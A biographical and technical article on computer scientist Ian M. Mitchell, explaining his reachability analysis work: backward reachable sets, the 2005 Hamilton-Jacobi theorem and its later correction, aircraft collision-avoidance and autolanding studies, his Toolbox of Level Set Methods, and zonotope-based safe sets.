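# Ian M. Mitchell: From Reachability Research at Stanford to the University of British Columbia

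## Ian Mitchell's career and the safety question he works on

Ian M. Mitchell is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He develops methods for computing which states of a machine are safe and which commands will keep it in those states. He has applied these methods to aircraft, the automatic delivery of anaesthetics and powered wheelchairs. Most of this work belongs to reachability analysis, the study of which states a moving system can reach and from which starting states. UBC Computer Science lists his research areas on its *Faculty* page as formal methods (using mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended), robotics and scientific computing.

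The same page shows him on leave from July 2025 to June 2026. UBC Computer Science's profile *Ian Mitchell* lists him as teaching CPSC 203, a course on programming, problem solving and algorithms, in both terms of the winter session that began in September 2026.

### From UBC to Stanford and back

Mitchell grew up in British Columbia and earned a bachelor's degree in engineering physics at UBC in 1994. He stayed for a master's in computer science. His biographies date the degree to 1997, although the university library dates the thesis to 1996.

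That thesis, *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely* (1996), is about arbiters, circuits that decide which of several clients may use a shared resource. Any arbiter must have at least one of three flaws. It needs requests to arrive in step, it may give two clients access at once, or it may hang and never decide. Mitchell studied the kind that can hang, and proved that a simplified "toy" arbiter has zero probability of hanging for ever. A state of the circuit is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. The states from which the toy stays stuck for ever form a set of lower dimension than the space of all its states, so a state chosen at random has zero probability of being in that set, just as a point chosen at random on a sheet of paper has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. The proof holds even if the requests change while the circuit is still undecided,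 a case that earlier published results had left out. It does not extend to the second circuit in the thesis, an interlock that engineers had used and studied widely, for which Mitchell could only draw parallels with the toy.

Mitchell worked on the arbiters with Mark Greenstreet, a UBC computer scientist who is still his colleague. The two then wrote Mitchell's first papers on reachability. In the publication list on his website, *Ian M. Mitchell*, he dates these papers to 1998 and 1999, when he had already left for Stanford. Their collaboration produced Coho, a program that computes all the states a system might reach from any of its possible starting states.

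The difficulty for such a program is storing the set of states. With two variables the set is a flat shape, which many fast algorithms can handle, but with seven it is a seven-dimensional solid, and a general description of it quickly becomes too complex. Mitchell (2008) explains in the lecture slides *Lagrangian Approaches to Forward Reachability in Continuous State Spaces* how Coho avoids this problem. It keeps only the shadows that the solid casts on certain planes, one for each chosen pair of variables, and moves the edges of those shadows forward in time. Together the shadows define a solid that Greenstreet and Mitchell named a "projectagon". It may be larger than the true set but must never be smaller, so if the projectagon stays clear of the bad states, the system does too. If it touches them, the alarm may be false. By 2007 Greenstreet and another colleague, Yan, had used Coho on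 a realistic seven-variable model of a circuit element. Mitchell notes in the slides that projectagons do not scale to as many dimensions as ellipsoids do, but they can represent sets with dents in them, which ellipsoids cannot.

Mitchell spent five years at Stanford and received his doctorate in scientific computing and computational mathematics in 2002. Two records differ on who advised him. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Ian Michael Mitchell* lists Ronald Fedkiw first and Claire Tomlin second. The signature page of his dissertation, *Application of Level Set Methods to Control and Reachability Problems* (2002), lists only Tomlin, then in Stanford's aeronautics and astronautics department, as principal adviser. Fedkiw, a computer scientist, and Stephen Boyd, an electrical engineer, signed without that title. The signature page deserves more weight because the signatories signed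 it at the time, whereas the genealogy database accepts additions and corrections from its readers.

Still, it is easy to see how Fedkiw came to share the credit. In his preface, Mitchell calls Tomlin his supervisor and says he built on two bodies of work. The first was her thesis research on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between discrete modes, as an aircraft does under an autopilot. The second was level set methods, numerical techniques that store a moving boundary as the zero contour of a function on a grid. Fedkiw taught him these methods. Mitchell also thanks Greenstreet for the work that led to the dissertation's chapter on projections.

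The dissertation draws on papers with many co-authors. Mitchell claimed as his own the theory, algorithms and programs that compute the sets of unsafe states. The models of aircraft and other systems in his examples came from co-authors or earlier literature. Three years later he published the central theorem in a journal with Tomlin and Alexandre Bayen, a fellow member of Tomlin's laboratory.

After Stanford, Mitchell did a year of postdoctoral work. The UBC Designing for People biography *Ian Mitchell* divides that year between the electrical engineering and computer science department at Berkeley and the computer science department at Stanford, while his UBC profile lists only Berkeley and calls the post "visiting faculty". He returned to UBC as an assistant professor in 2003, became an associate professor in 2009 and has been a full professor since 2017. During these years he released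 the Toolbox of Level Set Methods, a software package for the kind of computation his dissertation describes, and led the engineering side of a Canadian research project on powered wheelchairs.

Mitchell also served as associate head for undergraduate affairs, coordinating the department's response to rising demand for computing courses. He became head of department on 1 January 2021, for what UBC Science announced as a five-year term, and held the post until 2023. Joanna McGrenere and Margo Seltzer took over as co-heads on 1 September of that year. According to UBC Computer Science, the department had more than 60 faculty members and 2,700 undergraduates at the time.

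Mitchell appears to have made no public statement on the risks or governance of AI. UBC News, in its expert profile *Ian Mitchell*, recommends him to journalists on safety-critical systems, robotics, scientific computing and assistive technology. He is not on UBC News' June 2023 list, *UBC experts on artificial intelligence*, which includes Alan Mackworth, his co-author on several wheelchair studies, as someone to ask about AI safety and existential threat. This is weak evidence about his opinions, since most people on the list work on AI or its effects and Mitchell's listed fields are different.

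### States that are already lost

A car driving straight at a wall illustrates the question behind this work. The car's state at any moment is a pair of numbers, its distance from the wall and its speed, so the system has dimension two. The driver can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Braking is the control input, the part of the system's behaviour that a driver or designer chooses.

At 20 metres per second, the car takes 4 seconds to stop under full braking. Its average speed during that time is 10 metres per second, so it needs 40 metres. If the wall is 39 metres away, braking can't prevent a crash, even if the car is in perfect order. At any speed v, the stopping distance is v² divided by twice the braking rate, which here is v²/10. That makes 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 90 metres at 30. On a graph of distance against speed, the curve v²/10 separates the states in which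 the driver can still stop in time from those in which a crash is unavoidable.

Control theorists call the set of lost states a backward reachable set. To define one, an analyst first picks a target set, which in safety work contains the states that count as failure (here, distance zero or less). The backward reachable set consists of all states from which the system can be driven into the target within a given time, whatever the control input does. Under full braking from 20 metres per second, the car covers 17.5 metres in one second, 30 in two, 37.5 in three and 40 in four, when it stops. The lost states at that speed therefore extend 17.5 metres from the wall for a time limit of one second, and 40 metres for a limit of four seconds or more.

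So far only the driver has influenced the car, but real braking also depends on the road. Mitchell's formulation has a second input, the disturbance input, for whatever the designer does not control, such as noise, errors in the model or the actions of another vehicle. The analysis treats this input as an adversary that always makes the worst choice available. If the road can reduce full braking to anything between 5 and 4 metres per second squared, the adversary picks 4. The stopping distance at 20 metres per second then rises from 40 to 50 metres, and every state between those distances is also lost. This is deliberately pessimistic, because a car at 45 metres would stop with room to spare on a dry road, but the driver cannot count on a dry road. In return, the designer gets a guarantee that holds for every road the model allows. It does not cover a patch of ice that cuts braking to 2 metres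 per second squared, which is outside the model.

The usual way to check a design is simulation. In the introduction to his dissertation, Mitchell credits it with exposing flaws far faster and more cheaply than a physical prototype would, but he objects that each simulation follows only one trajectory, or possible course of events. If the car is 65 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, simulated drivers who brake at once, after half a second and after a full second stop with 25, 15 and 5 metres to spare. Those three runs would not reveal that a driver who waits a second and a half hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. Testing that longer delay is an obvious step for a car this simple, but Mitchell points out that for a system with many variables and inputs, even a few million runs might miss an isolated but important case.

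The backward reachable set deals with all the drivers at once. At 65 metres the car is outside it, so a safe course of action exists. If the driver does nothing, the car reaches the edge of the set after 25 metres, or 1.25 seconds, and that is the last moment to brake. So the set provides a control rule as well as showing whether a safe course of action exists. The driver can do anything in the interior of the safe region but must brake fully at its edge. A driver who ignores this rule can still crash from 65 metres, so being outside the set does not make the car safe whatever the driver does.

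Mitchell introduces the problem with an example from air traffic. The US aviation regulator required airliners at cruising altitude to stay five miles apart horizontally, so any closer pair of positions counts as a collision and belongs to the target set. The backward reachable set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft, and a pilot who sees another plane enter it has reason for alarm. It does not extend behind the aircraft, because an airliner always moves forward. A designer can check a collision-avoidance procedure by comparing this set with the states in which the procedure might begin. If the two overlap, the procedure may be unsafe and needs changing.

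Coho instead works forward from the starting states to compute a forward reachable set. Mitchell notes in his 2008 slides that the forward and backward computations are interchangeable for a system whose motion can be reversed in time. But working backward from failure produces a set of dangerous states that does not depend on where the system starts.

One school formula was enough to analyze the car, but most systems that engineers care about have no such formula, and their states cannot be checked one by one. Software for verifying purely digital systems can come close to doing that, because those systems have finitely many states and a program can list them, often in compressed form. Distance and speed vary continuously, so even the small car has infinitely many states. Finding the backward reachable set of an aircraft therefore requires a way to describe a region containing infinitely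 many states and to work out how that region grows as the time limit lengthens. In his dissertation, Mitchell described the region by a function that is negative or zero inside it and positive outside, and he defined that function as the solution of a partial differential equation.

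## The proof: computing unsafe states with Tomlin and Bayen

By 2000 Tomlin, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry had published a method for finding the unsafe states of a hybrid system. Its hardest step is computing how the unsafe region grows as the time limit lengthens within a single mode, such as one setting of an autopilot. They had an equation for that growth, but its solution could jump between values, and jumps are hard to handle numerically. The level set methods that Mitchell was learning from Fedkiw track a moving boundary accurately as long as the function describing it is continuous. To use them on this problem, he needed an equation that had a continuous solution and still gave the right set.

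In their first attempt, also in 2000, he and Tomlin solved a simpler equation and then took the lowest value the solution had reached at each state. This method ran well on a computer but could give wrong answers for nonconvex problems, such as those where the target has dents. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) presents a third equation that avoids both faults, with a proof.

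Bayen also led much of the applied work. He was first author of a 2003 paper that tried the method on air traffic records and of a 2007 study of landing aircraft. Meeko Oishi, also in Tomlin's laboratory, co-authored the landing study. In the preface to his dissertation, Mitchell thanks her for introducing him to "the pleasure of being a coauthor without any writing duties".

### The game and its equation

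The theorem treats safety as a game between a control player, who chooses the input a, and a disturbance player, who chooses the input b. The state x changes according to the model dx/dt = f(x, a, b). A function g defines the target by being negative inside it, zero on its edge and positive outside. For the car approaching a wall, g can be the distance to the wall.

Time runs up to zero, so a run of τ seconds starts at t = −τ. The theorem concerns a function φ(x, t) that equals g at time zero and at earlier times satisfies

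Dₜφ + min(0, H(x, Dₓφ)) = 0,

where

H(x, p) = max over a of min over b of p · f(x, a, b).

Dₜφ is the rate at which φ changes with time, and Dₓφ is its gradient, the list of its slopes along each direction of the state space. When p is this gradient, p · f is the rate at which φ changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is that rate when the control player makes it as high as possible and the disturbance player makes it as low as possible. The calculation starts from g at time zero and works backward. According to the theorem, the backward reachable set for a time limit τ is exactly the set of states where φ(x, −τ) ≤ 0.

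For the car on a dry road, with a time limit long enough for it to stop, φ is the distance to the wall minus the full-braking distance, v²/10. At 20 metres per second, φ is −1 when the wall is 39 metres away, so the state is unsafe, and 25 when the wall is 65 metres away.

The minimum with zero is needed for systems that enter the target and leave it again. Suppose the brakes in the model keep acting after the car has stopped, so that it reverses. A car that starts 39 metres from the wall is 1 metre past it after four seconds, but after five seconds it is back on the near side, 1.5 metres from the wall. If only the final position counted, this run would be classed as safe. H becomes positive once the car would start to reverse, and without the minimum, φ would rise back above zero as the time limit grew. Replacing every positive H with zero prevents φ from rising as the limit grows, so the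 unsafe set never shrinks.

To prove that this gives the right set, Mitchell and his co-authors gave the disturbance player another input, a number s between 0 and 1 that multiplies f. At s = 1 the system moves normally, and at s = 0 it freezes. If the system ever enters the target, the disturbance player can freeze it there until time runs out, so checking only the final position is enough. Freezing creates no new way to fail, because a slowed system visits only states that the original system would also have visited. The new input also changes the Hamiltonian from H to the smallest value of s · H, which is H when H is negative and zero otherwise, or min(0, H). In lecture slides, Mitchell (2007) presents the change as a modification for "optimal stopping time", since the disturbance player in effect chooses when to stop the system.

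The last ingredient was a 1984 theorem by L. C. Evans and P. E. Souganidis, which links the value of such a game to its equation. For most systems φ has kinks, where its gradient does not exist, so it cannot solve the equation in the ordinary sense. It is instead a viscosity solution, a continuous function that passes a weaker test. At a kink, any smooth function that touches φ from above must satisfy the equation with an inequality in place of the equals sign, and any that touches it from below must satisfy the opposite inequality. Where φ is smooth, the two inequalities together give the original equation. Under the theorem's conditions, the value of the game under best play is the only function that passes this test everywhere.

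Best play depends on what each player knows. Real controllers react to the current state. The theorem lets the disturbance player also react to the control player's present and past inputs, but not to future ones. Mitchell and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because it is easier to turn into an equation. They also wanted any error to enlarge the unsafe set, and giving the disturbance player extra information can only enlarge it. The Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon University points out that the extra information makes no difference when the dynamics are separable, meaning that the effects of the two inputs add up.

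### Two identical vehicles

The main example in the dissertation is a classic pursuit problem of this separable kind. Two vehicles move in a plane at a constant speed of 5, and each can turn either way at up to 1 radian per unit of time, so neither can turn in a circle of radius less than 5. They collide if they come within a distance of 5 of each other. The pursuer steers to cause a collision and the evader to prevent one.

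Two positions and two headings make six numbers, but only the relative ones matter. With the evader fixed at the origin and facing along the x-axis, the state consists of the pursuer's position (x, y) and its relative heading ψ. If the evader turns at rate a and the pursuer at rate b, then

dx/dt = −5 + 5 cos ψ + a·y

dy/dt = 5 sin ψ − a·x

dψ/dt = b − a.

The terms a·y and a·x appear because the axes turn with the evader. The target function is g = √(x² + y²) − 5. The target is a disc at any one heading and a cylinder in all three dimensions.

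The first instant of the calculation can be done by hand. On the surface of the cylinder, the gradient of g points directly away from the evader, and turning the axes does not change the distance between the vehicles, so both turn rates drop out of H. If the vehicles have opposite headings, H is −10 directly in front of the evader and +10 directly behind it. In front, φ falls at the closing speed of 10 and the unsafe set spreads forward. Behind, the minimum replaces +10 with zero and the set stays where it is. If the vehicles have the same heading, H is zero all the way around the cylinder, so the set does not move.

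In the full computation, the set stops growing after about 2.6 units of time. The result is the original cylinder with a bulge that winds around it as the relative heading changes. The cross-section is largest for opposite headings. For equal headings it is still the collision disc, since the vehicles are equally agile and the evader can always get away. A sharp ridge along the bulge marks the kinks in φ, where two very different courses of play are equally good. Mitchell checked his software against an almost exact solution of the game by A. W. Merz.

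The same function also determines how the evader should steer. The terms of p · f that contain a add up to a(p₁y − p₂x − p₃), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the slopes of φ. The evader therefore does best to turn fully one way (a = 1) when the bracket is positive and fully the other way (a = −1) when it is negative.

A pilot far from danger has no need for such turns, so Mitchell built a simple safety filter, a program that passes on the pilot's command unchanged unless it could lead out of the safe set, in which case the filter alters it. The filter computes how far the pilot's intended turn would move the system towards the unsafe set if the pursuer made the worst possible turn, and adds a correction to cancel that motion. In principle the correction is needed only at the edge of the unsafe set, but Mitchell phased it in earlier to stop the steering from stuttering. In his animations the evader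 escapes when the pursuer starts outside the unsafe set and is caught when the pursuer starts inside it. However, the pursuer only steered towards the evader's current position, so the animations do not test the filter against the worst case. Mitchell called the results preliminary and reported that the filter could still be unstable.

Bayen's 2003 air traffic paper used the same three equations, with speeds and turn rates taken from flight records and a separation of five nautical miles. It treated each pair of aircraft as two games, one with each aircraft as the evader, and reported a conflict if either aircraft was inside the other's unsafe set. The controller resolved one conflict, between a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles and another from Philadelphia to San Francisco, by sending the second aircraft down to 24,000 feet. In about 1,600 cases from the centre that controls airspace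 over northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. This supports using such a simple model to warn of conflicts between aircraft at cruising altitude. These cases do not test the evasive steering, because controllers were already keeping the aircraft apart.

### Systems that switch modes

In a hybrid system, switching modes can take the system into danger or out of it. Tomlin's algorithm processes the modes one at a time. In each mode, it finds two sets of states. The first contains the states that are already unsafe and those from which the disturbance player can force a switch into danger. The second contains the escape states, from which the control player can switch to safety. The algorithm then finds every state from which the disturbance player can drive the system into the first set before it reaches an escape state, and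 adds these states to the unsafe set. It repeats this process across the modes until the unsafe set stops changing.

Mitchell contributed an accurate way to carry out the middle step, known as a reach-avoid problem. He solved the same equation for φ but kept φ at or above a fixed positive level inside the escape region, so that the unsafe set could not spread into it. The 2005 theorem does not cover this step, but the dissertation supports it with an informal argument that assumes the sets' boundaries have no corners. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2009) later developed a general framework for such problems that allows nonlinear motion, competing inputs and constraints on the state.

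Mitchell demonstrated the algorithm on a collision-avoidance protocol with three modes. Two aircraft fly straight at speeds of 3 and 4, with headings 120 degrees apart. The only decision is when to signal both aircraft to make an instant right-angle turn and fly a half circle. They then make another right-angle turn and continue straight on their original headings.

The algorithm converged after three iterations and sorted the possible relative positions into three kinds. The aircraft collide whatever they do in the first kind, and can safely start the manoeuvre in the second. In the third, starting it would cause a collision, but flying on is safe, at least for now. In part of this last region, the aircraft are on course for a collision and must eventually manoeuvre, but would collide if they did so at once. They have to fly straight until they enter a small notch in the map where the manoeuvre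 works, and start it before they leave. A rule that pilots must act as soon as they detect a conflict would therefore fail here. Mitchell found that a wider half circle enlarges the notch. He acknowledged that instant turns are unrealistic, and also analyzed a seven-mode version that replaces them with arcs.

### Landing an airliner

*Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation* (2007), by Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues, applied the hybrid method to a DC-9-30 on final approach. By then Oishi was also at UBC, Bayen was at Berkeley and Tomlin was still at Stanford. The state consists of the aircraft's speed, flight path angle and altitude. With the engines idling, the pilot controls the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and decides when to extend the flaps.

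The aircraft must stay inside a flight envelope. It must fly faster than its stall speed and no faster than 83 metres per second, descend at no more than 3 degrees and touch down gently enough not to damage the landing gear. The stall speed is 79 metres per second with the flaps retracted and about 58 with them fully extended. The target is everything outside the envelope. Removing the target's backward reachable set leaves the viable set, the states from which some control input keeps the aircraft inside the envelope.

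With the flaps locked in the retracted position, the viable set extends only a few metres above the ground, so a pilot any higher cannot land safely. If the pilot can extend the flaps, the set reaches the top of the altitude range that the researchers computed. If the flaps are already half extended, being able to extend them further adds little to the set, because the change takes at least ten seconds in the model and the aircraft may leave the envelope before the change is complete.

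This model lets the angle of attack change instantly. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for fully extended flaps, with the angle as a fourth state variable that could change only at a limited rate. At starting angles of 1 and 17 degrees, the viable set no longer reached down to the ground, because an aircraft close to the runway has too little time to correct either angle.

An earlier analysis in the dissertation examined the go-around in a larger jet. In a go-around, a pilot abandons a landing, applies full thrust and partly retracts the flaps. The lowest permitted speed is about 56 metres per second just before touchdown but 64 during a go-around. The computed sets showed that an aircraft could be landing safely at a speed too low for a safe go-around. The researchers tested this prediction by having a pilot try a go-around from a very low speed in a commercial flight simulator,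 and the stall warning went off. The pilot had expected that retracting the flaps might trigger the warning, but Mitchell was concerned that the standard procedure did not spell out what the aircraft would do at such a critical moment.

### What the theorem requires

Bayen and colleagues describe their safety proofs as "valid only within the limits of this model". Their model has no disturbance input, so the proofs don't cover gusts of wind. The 2005 theorem allows for bounded disturbances, but it lets the disturbance player vary an unknown constant, such as the weight of the cargo, from one instant to the next, which may be far too pessimistic. The theorem is also about the exact solution φ, but a computer finds only an approximation, which may err in either direction.

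In July 2026 Hirsch, McEneaney, Tomlin and two co-authors showed in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the theorem needs a further condition. For any given state and control input, the velocities that the disturbance player can produce must form a convex set, meaning that if two velocities are available, so is every weighted average of them.

Their counterexample has two state variables. The first changes at the rate a + b, and the second increases at a rate of 1. The control player can choose any a from −1 to 1, but the disturbance player must set b to either −1 or 1. The target is the point (0, 0). Starting from (0, −1), the second variable reaches zero after one second, and the disturbance player wins only if the first variable is exactly zero at that moment. By switching b back and forth quickly, the disturbance player can keep the first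 variable as close to zero as desired, so φ is 0 and the theorem classifies the state as unsafe. But b can never be zero, so the first variable must drift at least slightly to one side. The control player can then push at full strength in that direction, and the disturbance player can at best cancel the push, which isn't enough to return the variable to zero, so the state is safe.

Such errors can occur only where φ is exactly zero. A state where φ is positive is safe with or without the new condition, so the 2005 theorem may have counted some safe boundary states as unsafe, but it did not count unsafe states as safe. Mitchell had been more careful in his dissertation than in the journal paper. He proved there that states with φ below zero are unsafe and states with φ above zero are safe, and he equated the unsafe set with φ ≤ 0 only if φ has no flat stretches at zero. In the counterexample,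 φ touches zero along a line and is positive on both sides, so its slope there is zero.

Hirsch and colleagues give a corrected theorem that also covers games where the aim is to reach a goal. They write that the problem should not immediately concern practitioners. The new condition holds whenever the disturbance enters the equations linearly and its range is convex. That is true of the two-vehicle game, where b can take any value from −1 to 1. The landing model also meets the condition because it has no disturbance.

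## Numerical tests and software: the Toolbox of Level Set Methods and the limit of dimension

For most systems nobody can write down the exact φ of the 2005 theorem, so an engineer needs to know how far off a program's approximation may be. In January 2004 Mitchell published tests of his numerical method on problems with known answers. That July he released version 1.0 of the Toolbox of Level Set Methods, which lets other researchers apply the method to their own systems.

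### What the Toolbox computes

The Toolbox stores φ as a table of values at the nodes of a regular grid. The user chooses the range of each state variable and the number of nodes along it. For the car approaching a wall, distances from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, with a node at every whole number, give 101 × 31 = 3,131 nodes. The user also supplies the target function g (here the distance to the wall) and a formula for the Hamiltonian. If the driver can choose any braking rate from 0 to 5, the formula is

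H = −p₁v + 5 max(0, −p₂),

where v is the speed, and p₁ and p₂ are the slopes of φ along the distance and speed axes.

The program then works backward from g in small time steps. *The Flexible, Extensible and Efficient Toolbox of Level Set Methods* (Mitchell, 2007) splits each step into parts that users can swap separately. The program first estimates the slopes of φ at every node, once from the neighbours on the left and once from those on the right. It computes H from the average of the two estimates and subtracts a correction that grows with the difference between them. It then updates φ, discarding any change that would shrink the unsafe set. At the node for 39 metres and 20 metres per second, φ starts at 39 and its slopes are 1 and 0. H is therefore −20, and a step of 0.02 seconds lowers φ to 38.6. Later steps lower it towards the exact value of −1.

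The correction is needed at the kinks in φ, where the left and right slopes differ. Too little correction makes the solution oscillate, and too much rounds the sharp corners of the unsafe set. The time steps must also be short, because the calculation becomes unstable if the system can cross more than about one grid cell in a step. For a car at 30 metres per second and nodes a metre apart, the longest stable step is about a thirtieth of a second.

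Mitchell wrote the Toolbox in MATLAB, a language for numerical work that usually runs more slowly than compiled languages such as C++. He wanted to minimize the total time a researcher spends coding, debugging and running a program. On the project's web page, *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods*, he adds that MATLAB users can inspect three-dimensional surfaces while debugging. He kept the code reasonably fast by having each command act on the whole grid at once, which MATLAB does using optimized compiled routines. As a result, updating every node takes less time than picking out the nodes near the moving boundary. His own C++ program updated only the three to six nodes on each side of the boundary, but he saw no benefit in doing that in the Toolbox.

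Version 1.1 followed in June 2007. The current version, 1.1.1, mainly fixes bugs, and Mitchell lists it as working with two MATLAB releases from 2012.

He also built the Toolbox because the best level set methods had become so complicated that newcomers could not recreate published results, and specialists struggled to compare new methods with existing ones. The Toolbox came with all its source code and more than twenty documented examples, many of which recreate figures from textbooks and papers. Mitchell calls the accuracy of his examples on the time needed to reach a target "disappointing". On the web page he also corrects a figure in his 2005 paper with Jeremy Templeton, which showed the result for a circular target instead of a square one, and he provides code that produces both versions. In 2012 he, Randall LeVeque and Victoria Stodden published *Reproducible Research for Scientific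 Computing*, an article on tools and strategies for changing scientific culture.

### Tests with known answers

In *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, Mitchell (2004) measured errors on four problems. He placed thousands of points on the true boundary of each unsafe set, where φ should be zero, and looked up the value his program gave there. Because φ roughly measures distance from the boundary, this value indicates how far the computed boundary is from the true one.

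In the simplest problem, a point drifts down at constant speed while the control player pushes it left or right to miss a disc. The unsafe set is the disc with a pointed cap on top. From the tip of the cap, the point can only just get past the disc on either side. Mitchell tilted the problem because the results were suspiciously accurate when the tip lined up with the grid. The second problem turns this shape into a ring in three dimensions. The third has an unsafe set shaped like an axe head, with a sharp edge and two sharp points. The fourth is the game of two identical vehicles.

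These were the errors of his more accurate scheme on the finest grid listed for each problem, as a percentage of the width of a grid cell:

| Problem | Grid size per axis | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone (2 dimensions) | 800 | 0.09% | 30% |
| Ring (3 dimensions) | 159 | 0.4% | 32% |
| Axe (3 dimensions) | 159 | 1.9% | 90% |
| Two vehicles (3 dimensions) | 159 | 1.1% | 127% |

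In the vehicle game, where a collision means coming within a distance of 5, the average error was about 0.002 and the largest about 0.2. Refining the grid from size 50 to size 159 cut the average error by a factor of seven, but the largest error by a factor of little more than two. Sharp features explain much of the difference, because at a kink even an elaborate scheme can at best reduce the error in proportion to the node spacing.

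The elaborate scheme was still worth having because a simpler one, though almost as accurate on the cone, had an average error of nearly a whole cell in the vehicle game and a largest error of more than two cells. The simpler scheme also could not reproduce the edge and points of the axe properly. Mitchell could not tell whether the remaining errors came mainly from his solver or from the way he estimated φ between nodes. He ran these tests on code he had written before releasing the Toolbox, but the Toolbox includes the vehicle game, so users can repeat that calculation.

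### Accuracy without a guarantee

The set computed by Mitchell's method converges to the true one as the grid becomes finer, but on any particular grid its boundary may lie on either side of the true boundary. If the program rounds off a sharp ridge of the unsafe set, for example, it classes some unsafe states as safe. The 2004 tests recorded the size of each error but not its direction, so they do not show how often this happened. A cautious user could treat every state within two cells of the computed set as unsafe. That margin would have covered the largest error in the table, but there is no proof that it would be enough for another system.

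In his dissertation, Mitchell contrasts convergent methods with methods designed so that any error enlarges the computed set. Coho, his earlier program with Greenstreet, is of the second kind. He judged that few of these programs could handle nonlinear motion, and that those that could gave results too coarse to use. He also discusses a grid method that converges and can guarantee an overestimate. It comes from viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within constraints. This method records only whether each node is inside or outside the set, so it can't locate the boundary more precisely than the spacing of the nodes. Mitchell's own method is more precise because φ also indicates how far a node is from the boundary.

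### The cost of each extra variable

Every state variable adds an axis to the grid. With 100 nodes per axis, a system with three variables needs a million values of φ, or 8 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Four variables need 800 megabytes, which would nearly fill the 1 gigabyte of memory in the laptop that Mitchell used for his 2007 paper. Six variables need 10¹² values, or 8 terabytes, not counting the slopes that the program must also store.

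Computing time grows even faster, because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. Halving the spacing between nodes multiplies the work by 16 for three variables and by 128 for six. The Toolbox's code works in any number of dimensions, but in *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods (version 1.1)*, Mitchell (2007) warns that four or more are "a challenge". By then he had run a few applications in four dimensions and one test case in five, all on coarse grids.

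Later software has made the method easier to use and faster. helperOC, a MATLAB library for control problems, depends on the Toolbox's routines. hj_reachability, a Python package from Stanford, applies Mitchell's method to the same kind of equation with separate code that can run on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs speed up each time step, but a full grid with 100 nodes along each of six axes still has 10¹² nodes.

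In his dissertation, Mitchell had already tried to avoid the full grid. As in Coho, he computed only the unsafe set's projections onto planes with fewer variables. The motion in each projection still depends on the variables it leaves out, so he let the disturbance player choose the worst values for them.

In the vehicle game he dropped the relative heading and kept the two position variables, which let the adversary pick any heading for the pursuer at every moment. The calculation took less than a minute on a finer grid, compared with about 20 minutes for the full problem, and the result matched the true set's shadow to within the grid's resolution. An evader who stays outside this shadow is safe at every heading, but must avoid many harmless positions. If the vehicles have equal headings, for instance, only the collision disc is unsafe, yet the shadow also includes every position that is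 unsafe at some other heading.

Mitchell conjectured that the shadows always contain the whole unsafe set. The theorem he relied on assumed that the missing variables have fixed ranges, but these ranges usually change with time and with the other variables. This problem does not arise in the vehicle game, where the heading can always take any value. The quality of the estimate also depends on the choice of planes. In a test with a rotating ball, the overestimate became much larger when Mitchell tilted the axis of rotation so that none of his planes lined up with the motion. He still computed each shadow on a grid, so numerical errors could again make it too large or too small.

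### Safe sets with straight sides

In *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019) abandoned the grid. They looked for the safe set directly and described it as a zonotope, a convex, symmetric shape given by a centre and a list of direction vectors called generators. Each point of a zonotope is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram, and each further direction adds two sides. In six dimensions, a zonotope with 48 generators takes 294 numbers to store.

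Computing an unsafe set and treating everything outside it as safe does not work with convex shapes, because the region outside a convex set is not convex. The researchers needed a method that finds a safe set and errs only by making it too small.

In the simplest case the system has no inputs, and its state changes at each time step by the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), where A is a fixed matrix. The aim is an invariant set, from which the state stays inside a given box for T steps. The user picks the directions of the generators, which form the columns of a matrix G. The program chooses the centre c and a list γ of non-negative scale factors, one for each generator. After t steps the zonotope has moved to a new zonotope with centre Aᵗc, and |AᵗG|γ gives its half-width along each axis, where the bars make every entry of the matrix positive. The whole set is inside the box if

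Aᵗc − |AᵗG|γ ≥ lower limits and Aᵗc + |AᵗG|γ ≤ upper limits.

These conditions are linear in c and γ. Maximizing the sum of the scale factors under these conditions for every t from 0 to T is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A disturbance adds fixed amounts to the widths and leaves the problem linear.

In the first example, a point rotates around the origin by 0.2 radians per step, inside a square that extends from −1 to 1 on both axes. Over 32 steps, slightly more than a full turn, the true invariant set is the circle that just fits inside the square. With the two axes as generators, the best set the program can find is roughly a square with its corners on that circle, which covers about 64% of the circle's area. Nine generators allow a shape with 18 sides, which can fit the circle much more closely. Each calculation took less than three seconds.

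Control inputs make the problem harder, since a good command depends on the current state. The researchers split the command into a part that depends on the state and a part that remains free. A larger free part gives an operator more choice, and the user sets how to weigh this choice against the size of the safe set. The problem is then no longer linear, but it is still convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. In a test with a simple object whose position and speed had to stay within limits, the program found no safe set without the state-dependent part.

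The largest example was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are its horizontal and vertical positions and velocities, its roll angle and its roll rate. The goal was to compute a discriminating set, a set of states from which some choice of commands keeps the drone within limits against every allowed disturbance. The drone's motion is nonlinear, so the researchers approximated it with a linear model near hover. They calculated the largest error this could cause in the accelerations, added 10%, and treated the total as a disturbance. The program took just over five minutes on a laptop and used 11 of the 48 available generators. In about the same computing time, though on a slightly faster laptop, it found a much larger safe set than a 2016 study by Mitchell and others that used ellipsoids, and covered a period twice as long.

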